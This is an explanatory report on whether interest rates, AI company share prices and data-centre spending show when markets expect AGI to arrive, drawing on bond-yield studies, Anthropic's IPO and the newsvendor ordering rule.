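Whether the AI was safe made little difference to the predicted interest rate. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a bond is worth very little in either case.

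The last row is closest to the AI Futures Project's current view, which gives a 50% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything within a year or two. If investors shared that view and also expected explosive growth, real rates would be far higher than any in the data Chow and colleagues used, where they never passed 5%.

The table assumes 30% growth, but the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected even very capable AI to add only about one percentage point to growth. By the formula, an investor who agreed with them and was certain of AGI would want only about one extra percentage point of interest. Low rates could therefore mean that investors doubt AGI is coming, or that they expect it to add little to growth.

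### Do real interest rates predict growth?

Chow and colleagues tested the formula on inflation-protected government bonds. They compared yields in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with how fast each economy grew over the following decade. The data start in 1985 at the earliest. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. In their fitted line, each extra percentage point of yield went with about one extra point of growth, which is what the formula gives when γ is 1.

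They also compared interest rates with growth, both unadjusted for inflation, for 39 countries since 1954 and found a similar pattern, though they consider this weaker evidence because changes in inflation can drive both. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that earlier studies found a modest or even negative link between real rates and growth. Those studies used shorter-term rates or other ways of estimating inflation.

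The points on the chart of inflation-protected data aren't fully independent. The decade after 2000 shares nine years with the decade after 2001, and the four economies tend to rise and fall together. Chow and colleagues acknowledge both problems and did no formal statistical tests. None of these countries had a decade of 10% growth, so using the line to judge an AI boom means extending it far beyond the data.

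There is no comparable record for extinction, so the evidence comes from people who learn that they may die earlier or live longer than they thought. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This is decent evidence that expecting an early death changes how people plan, but it is less clear that people would treat a forecast of human extinction like a medical diagnosis.

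### Where rates are now

Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds (TIPS) yielded 2.95% above inflation on 3 December 2026, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). The 30-year version sold at a yield of 2.973% in August, the highest at any auction since 2001, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

| Real yield | Early 2022 | End of 2022 | December 2025 | Latest |
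|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | Below −1% | 1.6% | About 1.85% | 2.95% (December 2026) |
| 30-year | −0.4% | 1.6% | 2.58% | 2.97% (August 2026) |

The 2022 figures come from Chow and colleagues. The December 2025 figures come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) in ALFRED, an official data archive, and from the yearly change reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

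Halperin, now at the University of Virginia, returned to the question in September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra point of growth should add about one point to real rates. When the heads of AI companies talk about growth of 5%, 10% or more, that implies real rates near 10%. Halperin thinks such growth would "swamp everything else" that affects rates. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, a very large change, but they are still nowhere near 10%.

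Whether the rise is evidence of AGI depends on what it is compared with. If there is no chance of transformative AI, the simplest version of Chow and colleagues' model gives a real rate of 2.8%, which is almost exactly today's level and leaves nothing for AI to explain. But the model's rate was already too high in 2022, when the actual 30-year rate was 1.6%, so Chow and colleagues put more weight on changes in the rate than on its level.

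About two points of the rise in 30-year yields came during 2022. Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much likelier causes of that part than AI. Yields have since risen by about another 1.4 points. If AI were the only cause of this later rise, their model would imply roughly a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within 20 years. LEAP's experts give AGI about a one-in-three chance over the same period. The bond market's and the experts' expectations might therefore not be very far apart if AI had caused the whole later rise and AGI meant 30% growth, but both assumptions are doubtful.

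Monetary policy is the best-supported rival explanation. US consumer prices rose by 4.1% in the year to October, and by early December traders thought the Federal Reserve was almost certain to raise interest rates that month. TipsWatch attributes most of the rise in real yields in 2026 to the inflation shock. In late November, Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) also linked higher yields to oil prices and expected rate increases by central banks.

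Inflation seems to have raised even the yields that exclude it, probably because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep real rates high until inflation comes down. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February had been in the real part. Ordinary ten-year bonds yielded 5.08% on 3 December, only 2.13 percentage points more than inflation-protected ones, so investors apparently expect inflation to average about 2% over the decade.

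Government deficits could also raise real rates, since a government that borrows more has to persuade more people to lend to it. Borrowing for data centres could raise them too, because AI companies and their suppliers compete for the same savings. That borrowing is an effect of AI, but it doesn't require anyone to believe in AGI. A company might borrow to build a data centre because it has customers for the next five years, and its lenders might not care what happens after that.

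Comparing maturities might help separate these causes. If the Federal Reserve is responsible, short-term rates should have risen most, whereas an expected boom in the 2040s would raise the rates investors expect after the first ten years. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) puts the ten-year real yield at 2.40% in August. Together with the 30-year figure, this implies a real rate of about 3.3% for years 11 to 30, up from about 2.9% in December 2025. The ten-year yield rose more, by 0.55 points.

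That pattern fits both explanations. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a boom after two years also raised the ten-year yield by more than the rate for later years. Two-year yields are more informative, because AGI could hardly make people much richer by 2028. The yield on ordinary two-year bonds rose by 1.34 percentage points over the past year, compared with 0.96 for ten-year bonds. That suggests the Federal Reserve and inflation caused most of the rise in yields, though AI may have contributed a little.

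### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out?

Because many things affect the level of rates, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how yields moved around news about AI. The first version of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered major model releases in 2023 and 2024. They measured each yield 15 trading days before and 15 trading days after a release, then averaged the changes.

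Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points (0.12 percentage points) around the releases of impressive new AI models. If investors expected AI to bring explosive growth, yields should have risen. Most of the fall began about a week before a release, perhaps because some people had early access to the models. Inflation-protected and corporate bonds showed a similar pattern.

Under the formula, interest rates could fall because investors lowered their forecasts of growth, became less sure about growth, or decided that extinction or unlimited abundance was less likely. Extinction and abundance affect bonds in the same way, because money is useless after either, so bond prices can't show which one investors had in mind. Greater uncertainty should have affected longer bonds more, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this. They concluded that the average release had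 lowered the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points, or lowered expected growth by a similar amount if γ is 1.

These numbers are hard to believe when added up. Andrews and Farboodi's revised version of July 2026 covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. In it, the average release lowers expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year if γ is 2 and nothing else changes. Thirty releases would then have lowered it by about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi agree that the effects look surprisingly large and treat this as a reason to consider other explanations.

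#### Could it be chance?

To find out how unusual the fall was, they measured the changes around randomly chosen trading days, repeating this 5,000 times. In the first version of the paper, a change as large as the one in 20-year yields came up about 2% of the time. In the revised version, after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the figure was about 4% for the same window, but 13% with a window of 30 trading days on each side.

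The results are stronger for the 17 of the 30 releases that Andrews and Farboodi classed as good news about AI, meaning that the Metaculus date for AGI moved earlier around the release. For these, the corrected figures were 0.7% and 4%. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13. This makes it somewhat more likely that investors were responding to AI. But the Metaculus date has moved little overall since mid-2023, so many releases fall into one group or the other because of small revisions.

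Another odd result in the first version is that yields moved no more than usual around releases, but more often downwards. Andrews and Farboodi had expected larger movements, since important news should cause large movements in either direction.

#### Could other news explain it?

The releases of GPT-4 and Claude 1 came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when frightened investors were buying government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few such coincidences explained their result. Leaving out any one date made little difference. Leaving out two or three did not reverse the result but sometimes made it statistically insignificant. The fall around good-news releases also remained when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they took comparison dates from central bank meetings, inflation reports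 and other scheduled events.

These are sensible checks, but they can't fully fix the overlap between releases. Each window covers 31 trading days, including 15 on each side of the release, so the windows for the 16 releases in 2025 add up to 496 trading days in a year that has about 250. The statistical method therefore has to divide many days' movements among several releases. It does this by assuming that every release has the same effect, which seems unlikely when one is GPT-5 and another is a minor update.

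#### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in these samples are closed, meaning that the company does not release the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, used a sample of 24 closed models and 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around releases of closed models and rose by roughly 10 around releases of open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The technology is much the same in both cases, so yields should have moved in the same direction if they were responding only to AI progress. Perhaps investors expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open models to spread the gains more widely. Firms might also borrow to run open models on their own computers. The release dates may have coincided with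 other news, and the difference may be mostly noise. Björkegren stresses how little data there is, and the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones.

He also found no meaningful difference depending on whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later, a split that had strengthened Andrews and Farboodi's revised results. The samples and methods differ, so both could be right. But a result that changes when someone adds more models is weak evidence of what investors think about AGI. At most, these studies suggest that some bond investors may be paying attention to AI.

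### Could AGI lower interest rates?

The formula uses average growth, as if everyone got richer together. If the gains from AGI go to a few people, everyone else might expect to get poorer. Someone with ρ of 1% and γ of 1 who expects to consume 1% less each year would lend at a real rate of zero, however fast the economy grew.

Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy people have the most influence on prices, so if a small group expected enormous wealth, its members' reluctance to save would still push rates up. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

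Their first reply assumes that the people who get rich also set bond prices. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, they don't. Owners of shares gain from AGI, while people who depend on wages fear for their income and want safe savings. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, also argues that AI may lower rates over the next several years. PIMCO expects people to save more as a precaution and AI to improve investors' view of the government's finances.

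An earlier model from the same economist suggests the opposite, that interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), this happens because people believe that their wealth when AI arrives will determine their share of what follows. The two models suggest that the direction of the effect depends on who expects to gain and what they can do about it.

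Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates also depends on the kind of growth. If AI mostly makes existing goods cheaper, an extra dollar will matter less to people who already have plenty. But if it also creates things nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, people may want to save as much as they can to afford them. Andrews and Farboodi mention models of this kind in which faster growth leaves rates flat or lower.

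These objections weaken the argument from low rates a good deal, but they are less convincing against its most extreme version. An AI that killed everyone would leave no one with a reason to save, and in a world with 30% growth, most savers would end up poorer only if inequality were very high.

### Could investors simply be wrong?

Chow and colleagues give substantial weight to market efficiency because mistakes in bond prices are so expensive. They estimate that if long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, investors could gain about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds alone. They also cite cases in which investors worked out what officials had kept secret. After the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in producers of lithium, the secret ingredient, rose by 461%, while those of companies producing radioactive metals hardly moved.

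But a few well-informed buyers could move the shares of a small lithium producer, and they could expect to be proved right fairly soon. The privately held part of the US government bond market was worth about $17 trillion when Chow and colleagues wrote, and pension funds, banks and foreign governments hold bonds for reasons unrelated to AI forecasts. If nobody at a pension fund has considered how AGI would affect interest rates, the price it pays for a bond doesn't reflect a forecast about AGI. Share prices took weeks to respond to the pandemic in early 2020, even though it was already spreading and pandemics were a much more familiar danger than AGI.

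A bet on higher rates pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which weakens another objection, that few traders can wait 30 years to be proved right. At the end of 2022, a 30-year inflation-protected bond yielded 1.6%. If it made a single payment at the end, it would have lost about a quarter of its value after inflation by August 2026. Someone who bet against it would have made money, but from a rise in rates that probably had little to do with AGI. A fall in rates could just as easily have forced them to give up at a loss, even if they were right about AGI. Traders who use borrowed money have to survive every such setback, so they bet less than their beliefs alone would justify.

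The bet also appeals least to the people who are most worried. If AI causes extinction, the profits are useless unless other investors see it coming early enough for the winner to spend them. If AI brings unlimited abundance, nobody needs the profits. Chow and colleagues reply that only a very sudden catastrophe would leave the market no time to react, and that people who expect one can borrow now and spend the money, for example on making AI safer. But households and charities can't borrow at the government's rate. Suppose a charity expects AGI within five years and would pay up to 8% a year to borrow. If its bank charges 9%, it won't borrow, and its belief won't affect interest rates.

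## Why do share prices respond to quarterly results more than to ten-year AI forecasts?

Investors react to quarterly results mainly because one quarter's sales are evidence about profits in later years, which make up most of a share's value. A ten-year AI forecast covers those later years but rarely shows which company will profit. Short-sightedness also explains some of the difference, because many investors would lose their clients before a ten-year bet paid off.

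Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is an example. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, declared over a weekend in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 2% on the next trading day. On 4 December they fell by 8%. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) links the December fall to a Senate hearing with Huang and to a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly what it had been two months earlier.

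### How much of a share's value lies in the distant future?

Suppose a company's profits grow by 4% a year, it pays them all to shareholders, and investors discount them at 8% a year. Each year's profit is then worth 96.3% as much today as the previous year's (1.04 ÷ 1.08), and profits after year n account for 0.963ⁿ of the share price.

| Profits earned in | Share of today's price |
|---|---|
| The next quarter | 1% |
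| The rest of the first five years | 16% |
| Years 6 to 10 | 14% |
| Years 11 to 20 | 22% |
| Later years | 47% |

So about 83% of the price comes from profits after year five, and 69% from profits after year ten. Even someone who plans to sell next month depends on those profits, because the buyer will be paying for them.

When growth is constant, there is a simple formula for the price:

price = next year's payout ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

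If investors require an 8% return and expect dividends to grow 4% a year forever, a share that will pay $1 next year is worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or $25. If they raise their growth forecast to 4.2%, it is worth $26.32, about 5% more. Nobody could detect such a small change in growth from one year to the next, but investors could easily come to expect it after a good quarterly report.

### What one quarter reveals about later years

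In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Analysts had expected about $109 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026), so revenue was about 6% higher than expected.

How much a surprise like this moves the share price should depend on how long the higher profits last. If they came from one unusually large order that is never repeated, shareholders gain 6% of a single quarter's profit, which on the assumptions above is worth only 0.06% of the share price. If profits in every later quarter are also 6% higher, the shares are worth 6% more, a gain about a hundred times as large.

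Nvidia's shares rose at first but finished the next day 2.9% lower, according to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*, a digest of news coverage. The company had also raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75%. But Huang had resigned the week before, and investors were expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Analysts said the results hadn't settled doubts about Nvidia's leadership or about whether its customers' spending on AI would pay off.

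Investors could therefore accept that the quarter was excellent and still doubt that many more like it would follow. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, had told Roytburg in September, "They're so good that nobody believes it can continue."

The December report that OpenAI's revenue was about 20% below the company's own target contained the same kind of information. If that is the start of several slower years, OpenAI will need fewer chips in all of them, and Nvidia will lose far more than two months of extra orders. AI shares had already fallen in October on a similar report, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

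Still, quarterly results explain only a small part of the movement in share prices. In 2008, the accounting researchers Ray Ball and Lakshmanan Shivakumar estimated that the four earnings announcements a company makes each year explained about 5% to 9% of the variation in annual share returns.

There is also some evidence that investors don't overreact to quarterly results. In 1989, Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas found that American shares tended to keep rising for about 60 trading days after a surprisingly good quarter, so investors had at first given the results too little weight. If they had overreacted, the shares should have tended to fall back after the initial jump. Later researchers found that this effect had become much smaller.

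### Why did Huang's announcement do so little?

News about what AI will be like in ten years could, in principle, move a share price as much as a quarterly report. Suppose AGI would triple a company's profits from year ten onwards, and investors see a 20% chance of this. If they raise that estimate to 25%, the share price should rise by about 5%.

But Huang's post gave investors little reason to change their estimates. He had already declared AGI twice, and Nvidia's shares had fallen by 0.3% after he did so in March. That time, he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. In September he didn't mention that test, and nobody had shown that OpenAI's new model, Astra, could pass it. Huang also had an obvious interest in promoting Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips.

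Investors seemed to react to Astra itself. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15%, and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose by 2%. Luria thought traders were selling Nvidia shares to buy ones like these. Nvidia had also reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion two weeks earlier, so investors already knew demand for its chips was very high. Nvidia's 2% fall is too small to interpret with much confidence, because its shares often move that much in a day.

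METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which shortened many forecasters' timelines, was much more informative, but its effect on share prices is hard to isolate. Anthropic didn't list its shares until two weeks later, and Huang resigned one week after METR published. Researchers could compare price changes in the first few hours with those in ordinary trading, but it isn't obvious which way Nvidia's shares should have moved. Faster AI progress might increase demand for chips, or better software might let AI companies do more with the chips they have.

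### Who is short-sighted?

Analysts at banks and brokers usually forecast a company's profits in detail for only two or three years, and their "long-term" growth forecasts typically cover three to five. To value a share, they estimate the value of all later years as a single number, the terminal value, which usually assumes steady growth for ever. In the earlier example, if an analyst stops forecasting after year five, the terminal value makes up 83% of the price. AGI in 2035 would come too late to appear in the detailed forecast.

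Research on toys, beer and nursing homes suggests that investors neglect the distant future. In *Demographics and Industry Returns* (2007), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet studied products that people buy at particular ages. After a baby boom, demand predictably rises for toys within a few years and for beer about two decades later. If investors took this into account, share prices would reflect the extra profits long before they arrived.

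DellaVigna and Pollet found that share prices seemed to reflect changes in demand expected over the next five years. But changes expected five to ten years ahead still predicted how an industry's shares would perform, which suggests that investors hadn't yet taken them into account, even though these changes were far easier to predict than AGI. Investors may not neglect AGI as much, because it gets much more attention than the future demand for toys.

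#### Fund managers and their clients

Even an investor who looks ten years ahead may be unable to act on a forecast. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain that most professional investors manage other people's money. Their clients can't easily tell whether a strategy is good, so they judge it by recent returns.

Suppose a fund buys a million shares at $60 because its manager correctly believes they are worth $100. The price then falls to $45, the fund loses a quarter of its value, and worried clients withdraw a third of what is left. The manager has to sell a third of the shares at $45, when they are most underpriced. When the price later reaches $100, the fund's shares are worth $67 million instead of $100 million. A manager who foresees this will buy fewer shares at the start, so the price stays too low for longer.

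Julian Robertson's hedge fund company, Tiger Management, ran into this problem during the internet boom. Robertson thought technology shares were far too expensive and mostly avoided them, while clients withdrew billions of dollars. In March 2000, the month the boom peaked, he announced that he was closing his funds. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index then fell by more than three-quarters.

Waiting lowers returns even for people who invest their own money. Suppose a share is worth twice its price. If other investors realise this within a year, the buyer earns an extra 100%. The extra return falls to 15% a year if they take five years, and to 7% a year if they take ten. A small chance of being wrong could easily cancel out that 7%, so a bet on AGI is much more attractive to someone who expects others to change their minds soon.

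#### Executives and their targets

Company executives have similar incentives. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) describes managers who care about today's share price and can raise this year's profits at the expense of later ones. For example, a chipmaker could offer customers a discount to order in December instead of January.

Investors in Stein's model expect companies to use discounts to inflate their profits, and adjust their valuations for it. But a manager who stopped would be worse off, because investors would still assume the profits were inflated and would undervalue the company. Every company therefore keeps giving discounts that cost more than they bring in.

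*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that meant giving up a little value. The pressure to meet these targets has limits, though, since technology companies are borrowing heavily for data centres that will take years to pay for themselves.

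### Investors also overpay for distant growth

People who bought shares in companies with good long-term prospects have done badly. If investors simply ignored the distant future, those shares would have been too cheap and their buyers would have done unusually well. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) compared American shares by analysts' long-term growth forecasts. The tenth with the highest forecasts returned about 3% on average over the following year, and the tenth with the lowest about 15%.

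One explanation is that investors read too much into fast growth. Suppose one in twenty fast-growing companies becomes another Google, compared with one in a hundred slow-growing ones. Fast growth is then a good sign, but 95% of fast-growing companies still won't become another Google. Investors who act as if the chance were one in five will pay far too much for their shares.

Investors can overpay even when they are right about the technology. In March 2000, Cisco, a maker of internet equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company. The internet did transform the economy, and Cisco's revenue roughly tripled over the next 25 years. But its shares didn't return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.

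Large new listings also have a poor record. Terrats (2026) notes in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that 11 of the 15 biggest American listings since 2006 were trading below their offer price a year later, though 15 is a small sample.

Investors who judge the next twenty years by the last few quarters will both neglect the distant future and overpay for it. They will miss a change that hasn't yet affected sales, such as a baby boom whose children are still too young to drink beer, and they will expect a recent boom to last longer than it will. If AGI is coming, AI shares could therefore be too cheap before it affects profits and too expensive soon afterwards.

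### Why shares are a poor guide to AGI dates

Even far-sighted investors who were certain of AGI might not pay more for AI shares. The table below uses the earlier example of a company with 4% growth and an 8% discount rate. It shows how the company's share price should change today if everyone learns that AGI will arrive in exactly ten years.

| What happens after year ten | Discount rate after year ten | Change in today's price |
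|---|---|---|
| Profits triple, then grow 4% a year | 8% | +137% |
| Profits triple, then grow 4% a year | 14% | +14% |
| Profits grow 10% a year | 14% | +4% |
| Profits still grow 4% a year, because competition removes any gain | 14% | −41% |
| Profits disappear, because another company wins | Any | −69% |

The third row shows roughly what to expect for an average company if AGI adds six percentage points to economic growth. By Halperin's rule of thumb, interest rates would also rise by about six points. The extra growth and the heavier discounting would nearly cancel out, so a boom that everyone expects might barely change the average share price.

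Competition could remove the gains in the first row. If five companies sell equally good accounting AIs, each has to keep cutting its price until it barely covers its costs. The AI companies' shareholders then earn very little, because most of the benefit goes to accountants' clients through very cheap tax returns. Halperin told Roytburg that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up like the taxi companies Uber and Lyft, which make money but are less profitable than Google or Apple.

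The gains may also go to a company that few people expect. On the day Huang resigned, Nvidia's shares fell 4.3%, while those of two rival chip designers, AMD and Broadcom, each rose more than 5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Investors evidently thought that demand for chips would continue whoever supplied them, though Nvidia's fall alone might have suggested that they had lost faith in AI.

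If investors don't know which companies will profit from AGI, their belief that it is coming may not affect share prices at all. Suppose an investor is sure that AGI will arrive in ten years and that discount rates won't change. The investor gives a company a one-in-three chance of tripling its profits and a two-in-three chance of losing them all. The company's expected profits are then the same as they are today, so this investor would pay the same price for its shares as someone who had never heard of AGI.

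A fund that owned every possible winner would avoid part of this problem, but OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded when Huang made his announcement, so investors had to buy shares in suppliers and partners instead. OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and listed on 19 November. The price opened at $111.50, dropped to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). By 24 November it had fallen below $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price.

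Some of these movements had little to do with Anthropic. The Nasdaq index fell by 2.3% on the day Anthropic listed. The next day, Anthropic's shares fell by another 8.5% during a wider fall in AI shares (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). Prices of newly listed shares also tend to swing while investors work out what others will pay.

The later recovery of more than 40% from the lowest price is harder to explain by changes in the wider market. In the simple formula, a 40% rise requires investors to raise their growth forecast from 4% to about 5.1% a year for ever. They probably didn't learn that much about Anthropic's distant future in a few days. But its value depends so heavily on distant profits that small changes of opinion can have large effects, and nobody can show which opinion is right.

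Investors and technical forecasters had also been looking at different evidence about the same company. Before the listing, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, met major investors to calm their concerns after revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. METR's assessment, which also covered that quarter, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. Both could easily be true, because a model that speeds up Anthropic's own research doesn't bring in revenue until customers pay for it.

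Someone investing for ten years would want to know whether those customers will stay. Terrats reports that the number spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. But two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue, and many of the largest had no long-term contract. (Terrats thinks the shares are a reasonable long-term investment, but his own company builds its products on Anthropic's models.)

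### Reading the same news differently

In early December, Amazon released Ergo, its first open model. Suppose models like Ergo become good enough to force Anthropic to halve its prices. An investor watching the next quarter would probably sell Anthropic's shares straight away. An investor with a ten-year view would ask whether lower prices could attract enough new customers to make up for the loss. A technical forecaster might keep their AGI date the same, or move it earlier because several companies could now build such capable AI.

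| | Watches | What would change their mind | What they can mostly ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor watching the next quarter | Revenue compared with analysts' forecasts, and the company's own guidance | A missed target, or orders that customers delay or cancel | A new forecast of AGI in 2035 |
| Investor looking ten years ahead | Whether customers stay, how much rivals charge, and long-term interest rates | Rivals selling equally good AI for much less, or signs that high profits will last | A weak quarter caused by late deliveries |
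| Technical forecaster | How fast AI improves, and how much it speeds up AI research | AI doing core research without people, or progress slowing despite better AI and more chips | A fall in one company's share price |

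## How much computing capacity should a company buy when the date is uncertain?

A company that expects AGI soon may still be right to buy less computing capacity than AGI would need. It has to order data centres a year or more before it knows how much AI it can sell, and if AGI comes late, it may be unable to pay for them. Buying more makes sense mainly if a shortage would drive many customers to rivals.

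### Orders that outlast the money behind them

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. The contracts last much longer. In April, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and arranged to use Google's chips from 2027 to 2031, according to the investor site InterCapital. Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's prospectus.

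Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Shareholders can also sell their shares. This doesn't take money out of the company, but if the share price falls, Anthropic will raise less when it next sells new shares. It therefore has to plan for 2031 while relying on customers and shareholders who may change their minds after one bad quarter.

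The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, are placing even bigger orders. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their capital spending, most of which now goes on data centres and their equipment.

| Company | 2026 spending planned in January | Planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
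| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

Much of this equipment doesn't last long. About 65% of the third-quarter technical spending by Alphabet, Google's parent company, went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If a company buys servers for an AGI boom it expects in 2028 and the boom comes in 2030, a third of their useful life will have gone. Leaving them switched off until then wouldn't help much, because newer chips would probably do the same work more cheaply.

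### The ordering rule

A newspaper seller has a simple version of this problem, since nobody will buy yesterday's paper. The standard solution, known as the newsvendor rule, is to keep adding to the order until the expected cost of being stuck with one more unit outweighs the expected profit from selling it. The best order meets demand at this percentile:

percentile = profit lost on a missing unit ÷ (profit lost on a missing unit + cost of an unused unit)

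People measure data centres by their electricity use, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of computing at $10–15 billion a year. Suppose an AI company pays $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, used or not, and makes $5 billion in profit on each one it uses. An unused gigawatt then costs three times the profit lost on a missing one. The best order is enough to meet the 25th percentile of forecast demand, because 5 ÷ (5 + 15) = 25%.

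Suppose the company is now ordering for 2029 and expects the following:

| What happens | Chance | Capacity needed in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales stall | 20% | 5 gigawatts |
| Steady growth, but no AGI yet | 25% | 12 gigawatts |
| AGI by the end of 2028 | 55% | 30 gigawatts |

Counting up from the lowest demand, the 25th percentile falls in the second row, so the company should order 12 gigawatts, enough for steady growth, even though it thinks AGI is more likely than not. The next table shows its profit or loss in 2029 for each order.

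| Order | If sales stall | If growth is steady | If AGI arrives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 gigawatts | +$25 billion | +$25 billion | +$25 billion | +$25 billion |
| 12 gigawatts | −$80 billion | +$60 billion | +$60 billion | +$32 billion |
| 30 gigawatts | −$350 billion | −$210 billion | +$150 billion | −$40 billion |

Ordering 30 gigawatts would be best only if the company were more than 75% sure of AGI by the end of 2028. This makes a company's spending a poor guide to the date it expects. An outsider who saw an order for 12 gigawatts might wrongly conclude that the company's managers didn't believe their own forecast.

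The rule also assumes that the company can survive any loss. A company with only $50 billion in reserve could safely order at most 10 gigawatts, because it would go bankrupt if it ordered 12 and sales stalled.

### What if AGI comes a year late?

Amodei gave a similar explanation for Anthropic's caution. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later, so Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of computing power a year to match. But if revenue were then only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

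If Anthropic's annual revenue reached $1 trillion one year later than expected, the company would spend a year earning $100 billion while owing $1 trillion for computing capacity. The $131 billion it had on hand this autumn would cover the shortfall for less than eight weeks.

Amodei expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, was puzzled, and said he would happily spend $5 trillion on computing power for such an AI. Amodei replied that a company that bought for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the AI came a year later. Anthropic had instead ordered enough to do well if growth was strong, but not enough for another full tenfold rise.

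However, Amodei's own illustrative figures would justify a larger order than the 25th percentile. In his example, $50 billion of computing power serves customers who pay $150 billion. Each dollar of capacity therefore makes $2 of profit if customers use it and loses $1 if they don't, which puts the best order at the 67th percentile. But the company also spends $50 billion on computing power for research. If it must spend a dollar on research for every dollar it spends on serving customers, $2 of capacity brings in $3, and the best order falls to the 33rd percentile.

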